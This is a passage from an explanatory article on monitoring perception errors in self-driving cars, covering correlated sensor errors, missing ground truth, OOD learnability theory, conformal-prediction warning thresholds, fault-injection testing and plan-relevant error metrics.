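Different views of the same object helped more. Five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.24. All five were wrong at once on 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may be less correlated. But road scenes are also much harder than digits, and fog or a faulty clock can affect several sensors at once, so the correlation has to be measured on the vehicle's own sensors.

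The correlation between the networks' errors also determines how much testing a redundant system needs. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct statistical proof of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. If two networks were independent, engineers could test each one to a much lower standard, and about 52 million frames would be enough. At a correlation of 0.01, the total rises to 37 billion frames. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct proof.

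Berk and colleagues are more hopeful. They model a set of sensors whose perception fails when more than half of them make an unacceptable error, and find that testing is feasible if the errors are only weakly dependent. Their case study uses synthetic data, so it does not establish how dependent the errors of real sensors are. Dependent errors can also mislead a diagnostic graph, because two detectors with matching faults can outvote a correct third one.

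### No correct answer to compare with

In a test, engineers compare a detector's output with ground truth, a correct description of the scene that usually comes from human annotators. Hu cites the lack of ground truth during driving as one reason perception faults are hard to detect. To check the output, the car has only its sensor data, maps and messages, much of which the detector has already used.

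Unlike a monitor, annotators can pause a recording, enlarge a dark corner and check later frames to see whether a shape turned out to be a person, but they are slow. Gottschalk and colleagues put labelling time at about 5 minutes for a frame with boxes and up to 90 minutes for one with every pixel labelled. At 5 minutes a frame, one hour of driving recorded at ten frames a second takes 3,000 hours to label. If the detector is wrong in one frame out of 100,000, annotators would need more than 8,300 hours on average to find one error.

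Developers label only selected frames, often those with a high uncertainty score. This biases the labeled data, because annotators are less likely to see frames on which the detector is confidently wrong. Discarding scenes that look harmless is also risky. Gottschalk and colleagues keep such scenes in their estimate because fatal crashes involving automated driving have begun in situations that people would not have considered critical.

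A larger network can label recordings automatically, and engineers can check a sample of its labels by hand. These labels, called pseudo ground truth, cost much less than labels made by hand, but if the larger network makes the same mistake as the car's detector, the mistake will not appear as an error.

Some evidence of a failure arrives while the car is driving, but it arrives late. Suppose a detector first finds a pedestrian at 25 metres, and her speed and direction imply that she was in plain view when the car was 40 metres away. The software can infer that it missed her earlier, but by then the car has travelled 15 metres. Later frames therefore help more with logging errors than with preventing their consequences. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, this check cannot reveal the error.

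Without ground truth, a monitor has to compare the system's current behaviour with a definition of normal behaviour. Gupta and colleagues point out that any such definition depends on assumptions about the surroundings, and that the robotic monitors of the time did not check those assumptions. For example, if a robot built for level floors moved onto a slope, its usual limits would no longer apply.

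### When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised

Theorists have used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework to ask whether any algorithm can reliably learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, has a high probability of getting close to the best achievable error rate.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) derives a condition that the problem must meet to be learnable, and uses it to prove that the task cannot be learned in several settings.

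Suppose the training data for a novelty monitor contains ordinary traffic, including a few pale lorries. In one region, fallen billboards that look just like pale lorries on camera sometimes lie across the road, while in another they never do. The best monitor for the first region might flag every large pale rectangle, and the best one for the second would accept them all. An algorithm that uses only this training data must produce the same monitor for both regions, so it will fall short of the best result in at least one of them, even with more recordings of ordinary traffic.

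The conflict disappears if familiar and unfamiliar objects never look alike, because a single boundary can then be correct in both regions. Fang notes that the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in some practical settings, and gives the exact conditions under which learning is possible in several of them.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Garov and Chaudhuri argue that existing theory is highly pessimistic about OOD detection, which works reasonably well in practice. Under uniform learnability, the same number of examples must be enough for every case the theory covers. Non-uniform learnability is a weaker standard that lets the number depend on the case, so complicated cases can require more data. Several negative results become positive under the weaker standard, and Garov and Chaudhuri provide algorithms for the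 learnable cases.

For a car developer, the weaker standard may mean that enough data exists in principle but that nobody knows in advance how many miles of recordings are needed. All these results also concern detecting unfamiliar inputs, so even a perfect detector would miss wrong outputs on familiar images.

### A guaranteed miss rate from a few dozen examples

Conformal prediction makes no attempt to define what is unfamiliar. It takes any existing score and sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the share of missed failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. The procedure has four steps:

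1. Engineers define an unsafe situation, such as a distance to another road user that falls below a set limit in the next few seconds.
2. They collect M past situations that became unsafe. For each, they record the smallest distance that the motion predictor had forecast beforehand.
3. In a new situation, the software takes the predictor's forecast and counts how many of the M unsafe examples had a smaller forecast distance. This count is N.
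4. It calculates q = (N + 1) / (M + 1) and gives a warning if q is no greater than 1 − ε. The engineers choose ε, and a random adjustment deals with ties.

The probability that an unsafe situation passes without a warning is then at most

ε + 1 / (M + 1)

Suppose engineers have 39 unsafe examples and will accept a miss rate of 5%. The second term is 1/40, or 2.5%, so they set ε to the remaining 2.5%. The system then warns unless the new forecast distance is larger than those of all 39 unsafe examples.

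This works because, if the new situation is also going to be unsafe, there are 40 unsafe situations in total and nothing distinguishes the new one from the rest. When the 40 are ranked by forecast distance, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it has the largest distance, and so gets no warning, is one in 40, however accurate or inaccurate the predictor is.

With 19 or fewer examples, the system could guarantee a 5% miss rate only by always warning. A conventional statistical bound would require about 600 unsafe examples to show the same rate with 95% confidence, even if the monitor missed none of them. Because failures are scarce, needing fewer examples is the method's main advantage.

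Luo and colleagues tested it on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, using about 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set the threshold. The miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%, which is good for a test that took one trajectory from each 20-second scene. But if the system made a new decision ten times a second, even a 0.5% rate would mean up to 180 false alarms an hour.

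### What the guarantee assumes

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independence, but a change in conditions can violate it. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images runs at night. If all 39 unsafe examples came from daylight, the predictor might overestimate distances at night. Dangerous situations could then get larger forecasts than any of the examples, and more than 5% of them could pass without a warning.

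The driving experiments could not reveal this problem. The researchers pooled all the data and split it again at random for each of 100 trials, so the examples and the test cases came from the same mixture of conditions. They also appear to have used the datasets' labelled positions of other road users. If so, the tests covered errors in predicting motion but not pedestrians whom a detector had missed.

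The guarantee also applies only to the average miss rate across all unsafe situations. If a tenth of those situations happen in rain, a system that misses 2% of them in dry weather and 32% in rain still misses only 5% overall. Luo and colleagues list guarantees for specific conditions such as rain as future research.

Misses can also cluster in time. A 5% miss rate could mean no misses on 19 days and only misses on the twentieth. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such emergency, but concede that it may matter to a company with a large fleet. In their trials, the miss rates varied about as much as they would if misses were independent. But they used only one trajectory from each scene, which removes most of the clustering within a drive.

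The method does not limit false alarms. In a separate test with a robot gripper, the team replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate still met the guarantee, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the successful grasps.

The threshold depends only on unsafe examples, so developers can collect failures deliberately, without matching how often they occur on the road. The failures they collect must still resemble the ones the car will encounter.

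Statisticians have developed extensions for changing conditions, which Luo and colleagues list as future work. One approach gives more weight to past examples that resemble the present conditions. In fog, foggy examples would count for more, but the software has to estimate how much more, and there may be few of them. Another approach adjusts ε after each unsafe situation:

ε_new = ε + γ · (ε_target − m)

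Here m is 1 if the system missed the situation and 0 if it gave a warning, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. Every miss makes the system more cautious. This adjustment works for motion forecasts because the car can observe where everyone went a few seconds later. It is much less useful for a detector, since the car may never get evidence that it missed a pedestrian. Braking after a warning also hides whether the situation would have become unsafe.

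### Testing a monitor before it is used on the road

Developers cannot wait for enough natural failures, so they create them. In fault injection, software corrupts sensor data, a network's calculations or the messages between modules, and engineers check whether the monitor responds. Possenti and colleagues have released an open-source toolkit with 94 fault-injection routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each fault has four levels of severity. The toolkit inserts faults into runs of consecutive frames and labels every frame with the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity.

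Bursts make the test more realistic than isolated bad frames, because they show how long the monitor takes to respond and how a filter for repeated alarms behaves. But the labels describe faults in the data, not errors in the detector's output. If the toolkit adds a faint scratch and the detector still finds every pedestrian, an alarm from the monitor would be correct in a test of fault detection but false in a test of error detection. To test error detection, engineers must also run the detector and compare its output with ground truth.

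Possenti and colleagues describe several tools that inject faults into a complete driving system. AVFI corrupts sensor inputs, neural networks and other components in CARLA, an open driving simulator. DriveFI searches for the faults that affect safety most, which saves time because many injected faults have no effect. FADE can insert several faults with the same environmental cause, such as rain that affects both the camera and the lidar. This matters for testing monitors that compare sensors, because a single injected fault always leaves the other sensors healthy.

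Running the monitor on recordings of real drives, called replay, gives the most believable false alarm rate, because real roads contain puddles, reflections and odd shadows that a simulator may leave out. But the recorded car does not respond to the monitor, so replay cannot show what would have happened after an alarm.

In closed-loop simulation, the monitor's alarms control the car and other road users can react, so engineers can count crashes with and without the monitor, as Xiong and colleagues did with RiskMonitor. The results depend on how realistic the simulated images and drivers are. Physical tests, such as Aslam and colleagues' trial with a model car, don't need simulated images but cover very few cases.

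Even a well-designed test can mislead if few of the systems tested are safe. Berk and colleagues consider a test that wrongly passes an unsafe system 5% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 50% of the time. If 20 of 100 candidate systems are safe, 10 of those pass, along with 4 of the 80 unsafe ones. So 4 of the 14 approved systems, nearly 30%, are unsafe, although the test has a significance level of 5%.

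### Why a good frame-level score may not prevent crashes

Scoring a monitor by the share of wrong frames it flags gives the most weight to the longest errors, which may not be the dangerous ones. Suppose a detector misses nine parked cars on the far side of the road for 100 frames each and a pedestrian in the lane for 20 frames. A monitor that flags all the parked-car errors but not the pedestrian error catches 900 of the 920 wrong frames, or 98%, and prevents no crash. A monitor that flags only the last 15 frames of the pedestrian error scores 1.6%, but it may still prevent a fatal crash if the car has room to brake after the five-frame delay of half a second.

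False alarms can do more harm than a monitor prevents, even when it catches the right errors. In the earlier example, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour. If the car brakes hard at each one, and one needless hard stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, the monitor causes a crash about every 28 hours. If one dangerous detector error in 1,000 would lead to a crash without the monitor, it prevents a crash about every 2,900 hours. The monitor therefore causes about 100 times as many crashes as it prevents, despite its AUROC of 0.9975.

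### Counting only errors that change the plan

According to *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Farid and colleagues argue that failure detection should target errors that affect how the planner drives the car, rather than prediction errors in general.

Developers can apply this idea to recorded data by running the planner twice, once with the detector's list of objects and once with the correct list. They then measure the largest distance between the two trajectories:

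Δ = max_t ‖ x_detected(t) − x_correct(t) ‖

Developers can measure how much a perception error affects driving by comparing the positions the car plans over time with and without the error. If the detector misses a parked car behind a wall, the two plans are the same. If it misses a pedestrian in the lane, one plan stops and the other continues, so the planned positions are soon many metres apart. Developers can set a limit on this distance, such as half a metre, and train or test the monitor only on errors that exceed it.

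How much an error matters depends on what the car does with the information. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. Mistaking one for the other would change the response, so it would count as a relevant error, while confusing a van with a lorry might not.

A moving car has no correct list of the objects around it, but when two detectors disagree, the software can plan once with each detector's list and raise an alarm only if the plans differ. If only one disagreement in ten affects the plan, this removes 90% of the alarms that the disagreements would otherwise cause, but it requires extra planning runs.

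The comparison also relies on the planner responding correctly to correct information. With Uber's software, for example, adding a missing object of the "other" class might have left the plan unchanged even if the object was a pedestrian about to step into the lane. An error can also be harmless in one frame but matter a second later, because the tracker uses earlier positions to estimate speed. Whenever engineers change the planner, they have to reassess which errors matter.

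A stricter definition of failure, which counts only detector errors that change the plan, leaves fewer failures to study. If one error in 50 changes the plan, a failure rate of one in 100,000 frames becomes one in 5 million, or about one every 139 hours at 10 frames per second. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of these failures, developers would need to test it on 59 of them without a miss, and collecting that many would take about 8,200 hours of driving.
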